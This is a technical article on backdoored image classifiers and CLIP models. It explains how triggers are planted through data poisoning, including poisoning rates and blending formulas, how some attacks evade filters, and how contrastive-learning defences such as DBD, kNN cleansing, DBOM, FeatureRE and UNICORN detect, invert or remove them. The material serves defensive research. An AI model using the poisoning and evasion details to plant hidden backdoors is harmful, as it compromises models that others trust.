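# Contrastive learning for separating clean features from trigger features in backdoored neural networks

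## Backdoors, hidden features and contrastive losses

A backdoored neural network gives correct outputs on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. This hidden behaviour is the backdoor, and the class the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive is the target class. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where a trigger can be a sticker on a road sign or an overlay too faint to notice. Backdoors are a practical supply-chain risk because many organisations download their models or pay someone else to train them, and a backdoored model can pass every test on ordinary data.

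Contrastive learning trains a network to pull the internal representations of some pairs of inputs together and push those of other pairs apart. It suits the backdoor problem because a triggered image contains both its ordinary content and the trigger. If the network represents them separately, a defender who has never seen the trigger may still be able to work out what it is, or train the network to ignore it.

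### Planting a backdoor

The standard way to insert a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, first tested this on handwritten digits. They picked a random share of the training images and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each, which is always dark in the real data. They changed the labels to the digit they wanted, added these poisoned samples to the training set, and retrained the network. Training favours any rule that predicts the labels, and "bright corner means 5" is very easy to learn. Across all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit, error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to output the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

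Those two figures correspond to clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR), which nearly every paper in the field reports. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The ASR is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Images of the target class are excluded because the model would assign them to that class even without the trigger. An attacker wants both numbers to be high, while a defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing clean accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists a third quantity, the poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set. This rate can be tiny, as the next attack shows.

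### Patches and overlays

Gu and colleagues also attacked a traffic sign detector, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note, and more than 90% of the triggered stop signs came out as speed-limit signs. A trigger of this kind is a patch trigger. In symbols,

x' = (1 − m)x + m·t

where x is the clean image, t holds the colours of the trigger, and m is the mask, a grid with one entry per pixel. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the patch replaces the image; where m is 0 the image stays as it was. For a patch, almost all of m is 0.

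Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a picture into the whole image instead:

x' = (1 − a)x + a·t

Here a is the same for every pixel. With a = 0.1, each pixel keeps 90% of its own value and takes 10% from the trigger. Their triggers were a Hello Kitty cartoon and a sheet of random noise. They kept the value of a low in the poisoned samples so that nobody looking through the data would notice. They could raise it later when using the backdoor, because a stronger overlay works more often. In a face recognition dataset of around 600,000 images, 115 poisoned samples, or about one image in five thousand, were enough for an ASR above 80%. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) still uses the same formula as its textbook example of a trigger.

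The overlay is a global trigger, meaning one that covers the whole image. It differs from a patch partly in degree. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes both with one formula that has a mask and a blending factor. Full strength on a small mask gives a patch, and low strength on a mask of all ones gives an overlay. A wave pattern also fits the formula, since it is another fixed picture to mix in, but a warp, which bends the image slightly, does not. Its effect on a pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels, so no single t describes it for every image.

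### What the network sees

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Near the end, the list describes features that are useful for telling classes apart rather than individual pixels. The latent space is the space of these lists, usually taken just before the final classification layer, and an image's latent representation is its position in that space. The final layer only divides the latent space into regions, one per class. When a network misclassifies a stop sign with a trigger as a speed limit sign, the trigger has moved the image's latent representation into the wrong region.

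Clean features are the parts of the representation that carry the ordinary content of the image, while trigger features respond to the trigger and cause the target output. Gu and colleagues observed this division in their traffic sign network. They averaged the activations of its last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered ones, and found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, while the rest hardly changed.

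They then tested whether those neurons drove the backdoor. The backdoor had partly survived when they retrained the final layers of the American network on Swedish signs, with accuracy at 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. When they multiplied the input weights of the suspicious neurons by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images but only to 68.3% on clean ones. The neurons therefore did drive the backdoor, though the drop on clean images suggests that they also played some part in classifying those.

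Triggered inputs often form their own cluster in latent space, a property called latent separability, but some attackers design their triggers to prevent this. The overlap of trigger features with clean features is called entanglement.

### The contrastive loss

A loss is the number that a network is trained to minimize. The most common contrastive loss is NT-Xent, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* to help a network learn good features from images without labels. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that NT-Xent differs slightly from an earlier loss called InfoNCE, but that researchers now use the two names for the same thing.

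The method takes a batch of N images and makes two random variants of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. That gives 2N variants. Two variants of the same image form a positive pair. For any given pair, the remaining 2(N − 1) variants in the batch serve as negatives. The network turns each variant into a vector z, and the loss for a positive pair (i, j) is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

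where the sum runs over every variant k in the batch except i itself. The term sim is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and disregards their length: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. The fraction is the share of the total that belongs to the true partner. Training can raise it by turning the partner's vector towards zᵢ, which is the pull, or by turning the others away, which is the push. The quantity τ is the temperature, and it sets how much the loss concentrates on the hardest cases.

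A low temperature concentrates the push on the negatives closest to zᵢ. Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 to zᵢ and two negatives have similarities 0.5 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the loss is about 0.50 and the nearer negative receives 69% of the push. With τ = 0.1, the loss drops to about 0.02 because the lower temperature magnifies the partner's lead over the negatives, and the nearer negative receives 98% of the small push that remains.

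A related loss, such as the triplet loss, could replace this formula. The triplet loss compares one positive with one negative and falls to zero once the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is by a fixed margin. Both losses pull positives closer and push negatives away, and they differ only in weighting.

What the network learns to separate depends on which pairs the designer calls positive and which negative, because these formulas contain no term for triggers or objects. The network may also match pairs by a simple regularity instead of by content. Chen and colleagues suspected that cropping alone allowed this, because two crops of one photograph tend to share the same mix of colours. A network could then match positive pairs by colour histogram without learning much about what was in the picture, so they distorted the colours as well. A trigger is also a simple regularity.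 This helps a defender because the network learns it readily, but a careless choice of pairs can leave it mixed with everything else.

### Neural Cleanse and the size of the mask

A defender with a suspect model usually does not have the trigger. Trigger inversion is the attempt to reconstruct it by optimisation, using the model and usually some clean data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a multi-year programme on backdoor detection. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) called inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds.

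The template dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, started from a simple geometric idea. In a clean model, turning every image into class A takes a large change. In a model with a backdoor to class A, the trigger is a shortcut, so the smallest change that works can be no larger than the trigger. Their method searches for that smallest change. For a candidate target class y it looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise

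cross-entropy(y, f((1 − m)x + m·t)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x, where f is the model. The cross-entropy term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class y. The second term is the sum of all the mask entries, and λ sets its weight. The entries can take any value between 0 and 1, because gradient descent needs something it can adjust smoothly. During the search the method changes λ automatically so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class y.

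It repeats the search for every class, then checks whether any class has an unusually small mask. It computes the median mask size and each class's distance from that median. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation. A class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The method flags a class as backdoored if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. For example, if the median size were 80 and the median absolute deviation were 10, a class with a mask of size 20 would have an index of about 4.

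This works well on small patches. Wang and colleagues backdoored a traffic sign classifier using a white 4 by 4 square (mask size 16) as the trigger, and the search returned a mask of size 14.71 in the same corner. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. The match was looser on bigger triggers. For a 24 by 24 square (size 576), the search returned a mask of size 171, partly because the penalty removes any pixel that isn't needed to trigger the backdoor.

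The same penalty causes trouble with global triggers. In a 32 by 32 image, which has 1,024 pixels, a 3 by 3 patch that fully replaces what is under it has a mask size of 9. A 10% overlay has 0.1 in every mask entry, so its mask size is 0.1 × 1,024 = 102.4, more than eleven times as large, even though the overlay is far less conspicuous to a person. The mask can represent the overlay, but if some nine-pixel pattern also sends images to the target class, that pattern incurs a much smaller penalty, and the penalty will steer the search toward it instead of the attacker's trigger.

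The mask's size also affects the outlier test. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square trigger in their traffic sign classifier, detection failed beyond 14 by 14 pixels (196 in total) because the recovered mask was no longer unusually small compared with those of the other classes. A 20% overlay on the same image has a mask size of 204.8, just above that limit. The limit varies with the dataset, and in a face classifier with 1,283 classes they could detect patches covering 39% of the image. The comparison therefore suggests that the overlay could escape detection but doesn't prove it.

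Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions. They planted blended noise triggers in ten models. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in two of them and raised 24 false alarms. In one of the ten, the mask it returned for the target class had a size of only 574.5, although the noise covers every pixel of the image. The study tested 50 models in all, some clean and some backdoored with one of four kinds of attack. Over all 50, the method's AUROC, the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher anomaly score than a clean one, was 0.495, which is no better than guessing.

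Their own method uses no mask and reached an AUROC of 0.973. It searches for a faint change to the entire image, at most 4/255 per pixel, and scores each class by how easily such a change succeeds.

The preference for small triggers does not explain all of Neural Cleanse's failures, because it is also not very good at finding small triggers. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, by Tao, Shen and colleagues, had earlier introduced an inversion method that also penalises the number of changed pixels. In the CLIP-Inspector comparison, that method found the target class in all ten blended models, with eight false alarms. Tao and colleagues attribute much of Neural Cleanse's weakness to the product m·t. Optimising two quantities that multiply each other creates many local optima, where the search stops although a better answer exists. In one of their tests, Neural Cleanse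 ended with 725 altered pixels, most with mask values below 0.1, and an ASR of 66%, while their method reached 83% with 39 pixels.

Few people would now use it as their main defence, but much later work still starts from its formula. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) still treats mask size as the sign of a backdoor, and adds a second mask over the network's features. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) made a more basic criticism in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They argued that methods that constrain only the input assume a static pattern there, and fail on triggers such as a change of image style.

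### Separating and merging

When a global trigger is hard to identify from pixels, defenders can look in the latent space instead, which they use in two opposite ways.

Separating trigger features from clean features helps a defender find a trigger. The defender can search for a change to the input that activates the trigger features but leaves the content unchanged, and so doesn't have to rely only on the size of a mask.

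Merging means training the network to give a triggered image the same representation as its clean version. This helps to remove the backdoor, because a trigger that no longer changes an image's representation cannot cause the network to assign the image to the target class. The contrastive loss treats the two images as a positive pair for merging and a negative pair for separating. Merging also needs triggered images, so a defender who has only the model must first recover a workable trigger.

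An alternative to merging is to find the trigger features and delete them. Wang and colleagues tried this with the triggers that Neural Cleanse had recovered, ranking the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how strongly they reacted to the trigger. The top 1% were enough to activate the backdoor, but in the traffic sign model the team had to delete close to 30% before the attack success rate (ASR) fell to nearly zero, which lowered clean accuracy by about five points. In a face recognition model with only 160 neurons in that layer, clean accuracy dropped from 97.55% to 81.4% because the same neurons served both clean classification and the backdoor. Deleting neurons from an earlier layer worked much better, lowering accuracy by less than a point, so how separable the features are depends on the layer.

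Their other repair was an early form of merging that used labels instead of representations. They stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of a small clean training set, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one more pass. This lowered the traffic sign model's ASR from 97.4% to 0.14% and its clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%. Extra training on clean images alone left the ASR at 95.7%.

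Jindal and colleagues repaired their CLIP models in the same way, but with more controls. Training on images with the recovered trigger and their true labels cut the average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1%. The ASR was still 52.7% with random noise in place of the trigger and 47.0% with a trigger recovered for the wrong class, so the choice of trigger matters.

To remove a backdoor, a recovered trigger has to act on the network as the original does, but it need not look like the original. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical to the clean image, the real noise overlay scores 0.51 and the recovered trigger 0.93, yet the repair lowered the ASR of the blended models from 99.7% to 7.6%. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, since some vulnerability may remain after the repair even when the ASR is low.

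## Separating triggers from image content in training data

A defender with the suspect training set has the poisoned samples, mixed in with the clean ones. In the usual attack, each poisoned sample also has a wrong label, such as "cat" on a picture of a truck. The defender can train an encoder on the images alone and then look for labels that don't match its features, or train a model to identify both the trigger and the object in every image.

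### How labels gather poisoned samples

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), Huang, Li and colleagues traced the clustering of poisoned samples to the labels. They poisoned CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained one network on it with ordinary supervised learning and another with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses the NT-Xent loss and no labels. The poisoned samples formed their own cluster in the supervised network's latent space, but in the SimCLR network's they lay close to clean images of their true class.

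Ordinary training has to give a poisoned truck and a poisoned horse the same label. The trigger is the main thing the two pictures share, so the network learns to rely on it. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, estimated how strong this reliance has to be, using a linear classifier that gives class s the score w_s·x. Suppose it assigns a clean image x to its true class s with a margin of at least τ, and assigns the same image plus a trigger d to the target class t with the same margin:

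(w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ

(w_t − w_s)·(x + d) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

(w_t − w_s)·d ≥ 2τ

So the trigger has to contribute at least twice the margin, once to cancel the evidence for "truck" and once more to build an equal lead for "cat". Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only suggestive, but it shows how a faint pattern can outweigh everything else in the picture. The second inequality comes entirely from the false label, so training an encoder without that label doesn't enforce it.

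### Where SimCLR puts a triggered image

If the trigger is a small patch near the edge of a truck image, SimCLR's random cropping will often remove it from one of the image's two variants but not the other. The loss still pulls their representations together, so the encoder learns to ignore the patch. The truck fills far more of the picture and is a more reliable cue, so the poisoned image ends up near the clean truck images.

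Cropping can't remove a global trigger, since every crop contains some of it, but faint global triggers still tend to fail under contrastive training. According to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024), invisible triggers designed for supervised training resemble the alterations that contrastive training already applies to images. An encoder that learns to ignore small shifts in colour or sharpness therefore also learns to ignore these triggers.

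Pulling views of the same image together matters more here than pushing different images apart. Huang and colleagues also ran their defence with BYOL, a related method without negative pairs, and the ASR stayed below 1.3% for patch, overlay and warp triggers. A contrastive loss in the strict sense therefore works but isn't required. Training without labels isn't enough by itself, though. When Wang, Karami and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, their filter kept only 22% of the clean images, against 89% with SimCLR. The encoder has to group images by content, or the groups won't match the labels of clean images either.

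### Filtering and relabelling

Their cleansing method trains a SimCLR encoder on the whole poisoned set and then predicts each image's class from the images around it. The simpler version takes a vote among the k nearest neighbours (kNN). They set k to half the size of a class, which is 2,500 for CIFAR-10, because this filtered more accurately than smaller values. The other version uses an "energy" score based on the fraction inside the NT-Xent loss. For each class, it averages the share of the image's total similarity that comes from each training image with that label, then predicts the class with the highest average. Both versions reject an image if the prediction differs from its label.

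The kNN filter removed 96.8% of the 1,000 patch-triggered images in the dataset and kept 89% of the clean images. About 32 poisoned images remained, and a classifier trained on the filtered set still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 68.9%.

To fix this, the method returns some of the rejected images to the training set with new labels. If the neighbours' vote on a rejected image is more decisive than it was for 80% of the accepted images, the image gets the label its neighbours chose. A poisoned truck image is then labelled "truck" while still carrying the trigger, which gives the classifier direct evidence that the trigger doesn't mean "cat". This brought the ASR down to 4.2%. Relabelling without filtering left it at 79.8%, so the method needs both steps.

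The defender trains the final classifier with a supervised contrastive loss, which treats all images with the same label as positives. A truck image with the trigger, once relabelled as a truck, therefore forms a positive pair with a clean truck image, and the loss brings their representations together. The defender doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger, because the attacker has already supplied images that contain it.

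Decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD), by Huang and colleagues, uses the encoder differently. After the SimCLR stage, it freezes the encoder and trains only the final layers, on all the images with their given labels. The encoder places a poisoned truck image near other trucks, but its label is "cat", so the final layers fit it badly and its loss stays high. DBD keeps all the images but only the labels of the half with the lowest loss. It then fine-tunes the whole network with a semi-supervised method that guesses the missing labels, and repeats the selection after every pass.

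In the first selection, DBD kept 25,000 images, of which only 8 were poisoned in the patch attack, 6 in the overlay attack and 38 in the warp attack. Most of the protection depends on the SimCLR encoder, because the attack success rate was at least 98% for all three triggers when an encoder trained on the labels replaced it and the other steps stayed the same.

### Patches and global triggers compared

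The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results as percentages, using the kNN version of the cleansing method. The DBD results are for a poisoning rate of 5%. The cleansing results are for 1,000 poisoned images, or 2%, except for the warp trigger, which used 5,000.

| Method | Trigger | Extent | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
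| DBD | 2 × 2 square | patch | 100 | 0.96 | 94.92 | 92.41 |
| DBD | Hello Kitty overlay at 10% | global | 98.25 | 1.73 | 94.14 | 92.18 |
| DBD | warp | global | 98.64 | 0.39 | 94.29 | 91.20 |
| Cleansing | 3 × 3 noise patch | patch | 98.4 | 4.2 | 94.19 | 92.37 |
| Cleansing | 3 × 3 patch blended at 40% | patch | 99.9 | 4.2 | 94.14 | 92.13 |
| Cleansing | chessboard at 3/255 | global | 99.9 | 2.6 | 94.14 | 91.46 |
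| Cleansing | warp | global | 67.6 | 3.6 | 93.11 | 92.24 |

Global triggers were no harder to defend against than patches in these tests. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, DBD also brought the ASR below 0.4% for a patch, a noise overlay and a warp. Both methods reduce clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by one to three points. The cleansing method reduces it by 2.7 points even on unpoisoned data, because it always rejects some clean images.

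The extent of the trigger matters much more for defences that rely on a network trained with the labels. Activation Clustering, an older method, trains such a network and splits the activations of each class into two groups. The poisoned samples should fall into one of them. In tests by Wang, Karami and colleagues, the method lowered the ASR to 3.2% and 1.7% for the two small patches but left it at 100% for the chessboard and 68.9% for the warp. They explain that an image with a patch trigger keeps most of the features of its true class, so it still differs from the target class inside the network. With a global trigger, the image's activations can fall among those of clean images from the target class. SimCLR avoids this kind of entanglement because it never learns which class is the target.

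DBD's published advantage over the cleansing method in the table doesn't hold at every poisoning rate. As Wang, Karami and colleagues added more poisoned samples, DBD's ASR rose to nearly 100% in their chessboard attack, while their own method remained robust with 10% of the training set poisoned. They suspect that a few poisoned samples pass DBD's selection, fine-tuning on them teaches the network the backdoor, and the next round of selection then accepts more.

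### When the trigger becomes a feature

The contrastive loss can also lead the encoder to represent the trigger instead of discarding it. If a global trigger survives cropping, colour distortion and blurring, both variants of a poisoned image contain it, while most of the other images in the batch don't. The encoder can then lower its loss by representing the trigger, which distinguishes the poisoned image from most of the negatives. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) attributes the success of its attack on label-free training to the trigger covering the whole image, so that the model learns it alongside the image's own features.

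If the trigger feature is strong enough, the poisoned samples cluster with each other instead of with their true classes. With 5,000 of them in one cluster, all 2,500 neighbours in a poisoned image's kNN vote could have the same false label, and the filter would accept the image.

Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, found two arrangements of poisoned images in SimCLR's latent space. Most attacks, including an overlay and a warp on CIFAR-10, hardly moved the images from their true classes. Others, including a strong patch attack on an ImageNet subset and a clean-label attack, moved them away from all the clean data. The patch result shows that a trigger doesn't have to be global to become a feature. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. Checking for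 wrong labels therefore can't detect the attack, but the heavy distortions it needs make the images stand out.

Their defence, GSSD, handles both arrangements by fitting a separate probability model to the representations of each labelled class. If poisoned samples have stayed near their true classes, the target class's model has been fitted to trucks and horses as well as cats, so it assigns unusually high probability to images from other classes. If they have moved away from their true classes, the target class contains many images to which every other class's model assigns very low probability. GSSD checks for each pattern in turn, removes the suspicious images, and uses the class models to relabel some of them. On CIFAR-10 it reached an ASR of 0.14% for a patch, 0.77% for an overlay and 1.35% for a warp, with clean accuracy between 91.7% and 93.7%. GSSD must first identify the target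 class, and this step can fail for attacks that succeed with very few poisoned samples.

Later tests of DBD found uneven results on global triggers. *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2025) reports that a trigger that alters the image's frequencies had an ASR of 2.6% against DBD on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on the ImageNet subset, but 100% on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. On CIFAR-100, a patch had an ASR of 0.2% and an ordinary overlay 0.3%. The frequency attack's ASR fell to zero when DBD instead used a frozen DINOv2 encoder, which had been trained on other images without the trigger.

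The comparison is consistent with SimCLR having learned the frequency trigger as a feature, but it can't confirm this, because DINOv2 is also a far better encoder. DBD's clean accuracy rose from 64.1% to 90.7% when DINOv2 replaced SimCLR. Better features make wrong labels easier to spot whether or not SimCLR had picked up the trigger.

DBD also failed against Adap-Blend, an overlay attack designed to suppress latent separability. With only 1% of the data poisoned, DBD raised the ASR from 64.9% without any defence to 99.97%. The encoder was probably not the cause, because GSSD, which also starts from SimCLR, held the same attack to 0.22%, and the poisoned samples were still near their true classes in its latent space. DBD's selection and fine-tuning failed to use that information.

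The hardest case for all these filters is a trigger that moves images next to the target class, because the images' labels then match those of their neighbours. Wang, Karami and colleagues tested this by optimising a patch to bring images close to the average target-class representation in a substitute encoder, since an attacker wouldn't have the defender's own. After kNN cleansing, the ASR was 9.1% for a 3 by 3 patch and 33.4% for an 11 by 11 patch, which covers about 12% of the image. The attack transferred only partly to the newly trained encoder, but an ASR of 33.4% is still a serious failure. Attacks on contrastive training itself are also designed to place triggered images near the target class. Examples include *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) and *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024), whose trigger remains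 effective under many augmentations.

### DBOM: naming the trigger and the object

SimCLR-based cleansing detects wrong labels but doesn't identify the trigger. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) proposes DBOM, a method that tries to recognise the trigger and the object separately. It needs a library of known triggers. The defender stamps these triggers on clean images and trains the system to output a trigger and an object, such as "square patch, stop sign". For images without a trigger, the trigger label is "clean".

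DBOM is built on CLIP, whose image and text encoders it leaves frozen. What it trains is a set of smaller parts around them, including a repository of 20 visual prompts. Each prompt is a short list of learned vectors, and each has a key, a single vector for looking it up. For a new image, DBOM compares CLIP's image vector f with all the keys by cosine similarity and retrieves the two closest prompts. One is supposed to represent the trigger and the other the object. Writing a_trig and a_obj for their keys, the trigger-object separation loss for one image is

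−log [ exp(cos(f, a_trig)) / (exp(cos(f, a_trig)) + exp(cos(f, a_obj))) ]

The loss is 0.69 when the image is equally similar to both keys, and 0.60 when the similarities are 0.6 for the trigger key and 0.4 for the object key. Training lowers the loss by turning the trigger key towards the image vector and the object key away from it. The loss favors the trigger by design, since the main purpose is to flag poisoned samples.

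The formula is NT-Xent with one positive, one negative and a temperature of 1, but the loss isn't strictly contrastive because it compares an image with two learned keys rather than with other images. Since CLIP is frozen, the loss only adjusts the keys that DBOM uses to describe CLIP's latent space. It can't move triggered images away from clean ones in that space. If CLIP's image vector contains no trace of a trigger, no choice of keys will recover it.

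A further term, the diversity loss, is meant to keep the two keys from becoming too similar. As printed, it is

max(0, 0.5 − cos(a_trig, a_obj))

and this does the reverse. Two keys at right angles have a cosine of 0 and incur a loss of 0.5, while two nearly parallel keys with a cosine of 0.8 incur none. A penalty on similarity would need cos(a_trig, a_obj) − 0.5 inside the brackets. The mistake may be only in the printed formula. The experiments don't settle how much the term contributes, because Stein and colleagues varied the weight of both losses together. Performance was worst with the weight at zero and best at 0.5, so the combination helped.

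Much of the separation comes from ordinary supervision. DBOM learns a word vector for every trigger and every object. Each text prompt contains three vectors that a small network adjusts to the image, followed by one trigger vector and one object vector. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into a text vector. DBOM averages the resulting pair scores over objects to predict the trigger and over triggers to predict the object. Cross-entropy losses train both predictions against the known labels. Other losses train the prediction of the complete pair, using a mixture of the image and text vectors as well as the retrieved prompts.

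This construction also lets DBOM handle pairs that never occurred in training. Suppose the training images show a square patch only on stop signs, and yield signs only with other triggers. DBOM has still learned a vector for "square patch" and one for "yield sign", so it can combine them into a prompt and score that pair too. At test time it chooses the highest-scoring pair from a list that includes unseen pairs.

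Stein and colleagues tested this with six triggers on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Accuracy was slightly higher on unseen pairs than on seen pairs, at 97.3% versus 96.9% on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% versus 92.3% on GTSRB. These are probably best-case numbers, because the reported harmonic mean of seen and unseen accuracy on GTSRB is only 87.5%. A harmonic mean can't be lower than both of the numbers it combines, so the two accuracies must come from different settings of the classifier.

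The detection tests mixed triggered images into clean data at rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. DBOM found between 97.2% and 98.8% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and between 95.5% and 98.5% on GTSRB. Based on the reported precision, at least 98% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Deep k-NN, an earlier filter that also uses neighbours in feature space, found between 65% and 89% on GTSRB. The comparison favours DBOM because it had already trained on the six triggers it had to detect.

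The DBOM study pools its results across six triggers, including small squares, scattered pixels, a watermark and faint noise patterns, so they don't show whether DBOM handles patches better than global triggers. It doesn't test a warp or a full-image picture overlay. The study also didn't train a classifier on the filtered data, so it has no clean accuracy or ASR to compare with DBD's. Training one would matter because the roughly 32 poisoned samples that escaped the kNN filter were enough to preserve a backdoor. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, DBOM's detection rate of 98.8% would miss about 60 poisoned samples.

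### From poisoned images to the trigger

For reconstructing an unknown trigger, the useful output of SimCLR-based filtering is the set of images it rejects, though many of these can be clean. In the patch experiment, the kNN filter rejected about 970 poisoned images and 5,400 clean ones, so only 15% of the rejected images contained the trigger.

A defender who knows the target class can do much better by taking only the highest-loss images in that class. Huang and colleagues found that, of the 750 most suspicious images under DBD, 97.6% were poisoned in the patch attack, 94.7% in the overlay attack and 100% in the warp attack. The defender would then have hundreds of real examples of the trigger, which are unavailable to someone who has only the finished model.

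Neither team went on to extract the pattern. If the trigger is a fixed overlay, simple averaging might recover much of it. Subtracting the average of comparable clean images from the average of the poisoned ones leaves the blending factor a times the difference between the trigger and the average clean image. With a = 0.1, a trigger pixel that differs from the average by half the brightness range would leave a shift of 5% of that range. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the range, so averaging 700 images leaves a random error of around 1%, and the overlay should be visible. The chessboard changes each affected pixel by only 3/255, or 1.2%, barely more than the error. A warp has no fixed picture to recover, and averaging warped images mostly gives a blur.

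DBOM can identify the trigger on each image only if the trigger's pattern is already in its library. Stein and colleagues leave the discovery of entirely new triggers to future work. DBOM learns its prompts as vectors for CLIP and has no step that turns them back into pixels.

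## UNICORN: separating activations while searching for the trigger

Like Neural Cleanse, the 2023 trigger inversion method UNICORN needs only the trained model and a few clean images. It also requires the recovered trigger to work through a small share of the network's activations, and to keep working when the other activations come from a different image. The idea grew out of FeatureRE, which largely the same team published a year earlier.

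### FeatureRE and the hyperplane

Wang, Mei and colleagues proposed FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* to address the weakness of methods that constrain only the input. They reasoned that a trigger works on almost any image, so once the network has detected it, the other features should not affect the output. To check this, they trained six backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, each with a different attack, and plotted the activations of the last convolutional layer in three dimensions. Two axes showed the main variation among clean images, and the third showed the activation of the 3% of neurons that contributed most to the backdoor. Most triggered images had nearly the same value on the third axis and so lay close to a plane, while the clean images did not.

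They call this sheet a hyperplane and write it as

H = {a : m·a = m·t}

where a is the list of activations, m is a mask that selects the trigger neurons, and t holds the values those neurons take when the trigger is present. (Strictly, a hyperplane fixes one number, and fixing many gives a flat subspace of lower dimension.) The other activations can vary freely, which is the sense in which they call trigger features orthogonal to clean ones.

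The defender knows neither m nor t. FeatureRE therefore trains a network F that alters clean images, and searches for the mask at the same time. For each candidate target class y it minimises

cross-entropy(y, B((1 − m)·a + m·t))

where a comes from a clean image, B is the part of the model after the last convolutional layer, and t is the average of the masked activations over the altered images F(x). The altered images must stay close to the originals, and the mask can cover at most 5% of the activations. The masked activations must also have a low standard deviation across images, which is how the hyperplane enters the search. This constraint pulls the trigger features of different images together, but no term pushes them away from anything, so it is not a contrastive loss.

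FeatureRE flags a class if inserting t into clean activations makes the network assign more than 80% of them to that class. It then applies a separate test to screen out universal adversarial patterns, which make a network misclassify most images although nobody planted them. With ten clean images per class, it correctly classified an average of 93% of models as clean or backdoored. The attacks included patches, photo filters, warps and "input-aware" triggers, where a generator network makes a new trigger for each image.

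To repair a model, FeatureRE flips the sign of every activation in the mask. This lowered the average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The mask has to be large enough. In the warp attack, flipping 1% of the activations left the ASR at 57.75%, while flipping 2% lowered it to 0.5%.

Average detection accuracy also depended on the layer, rising from 86.5% at the ninth convolutional layer to 94.75% at the last. For patches it levelled off by the thirteenth layer, but for input-aware triggers it kept rising through the last layer. A possible explanation comes from *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), a later method that treats a trigger as a roughly linear direction in latent space. Simple patterns can cause a consistent shift in early layers, while more structured triggers may do so only in deeper ones.

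Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that a successful attack can't avoid this separation. They tested the claim by training networks with an extra loss that works against the separation. Detection accuracy fell to 65%, but clean accuracy also dropped from 94.34% to 87.36% and the ASR from 99.98% to 93.67%. An attacker might not accept losing seven points of clean accuracy, but a backdoor with an ASR of 94% still works, so the separation looks more like a usual result of training than a necessity.

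### A trigger in a transformed image

FeatureRE places few limits on how F may alter an image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, gave the alteration a definite form by adding a transformation φ to the formula that Neural Cleanse uses:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

Here φ converts the image into another representation, the mask m and pattern t modify that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into pixels. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's.

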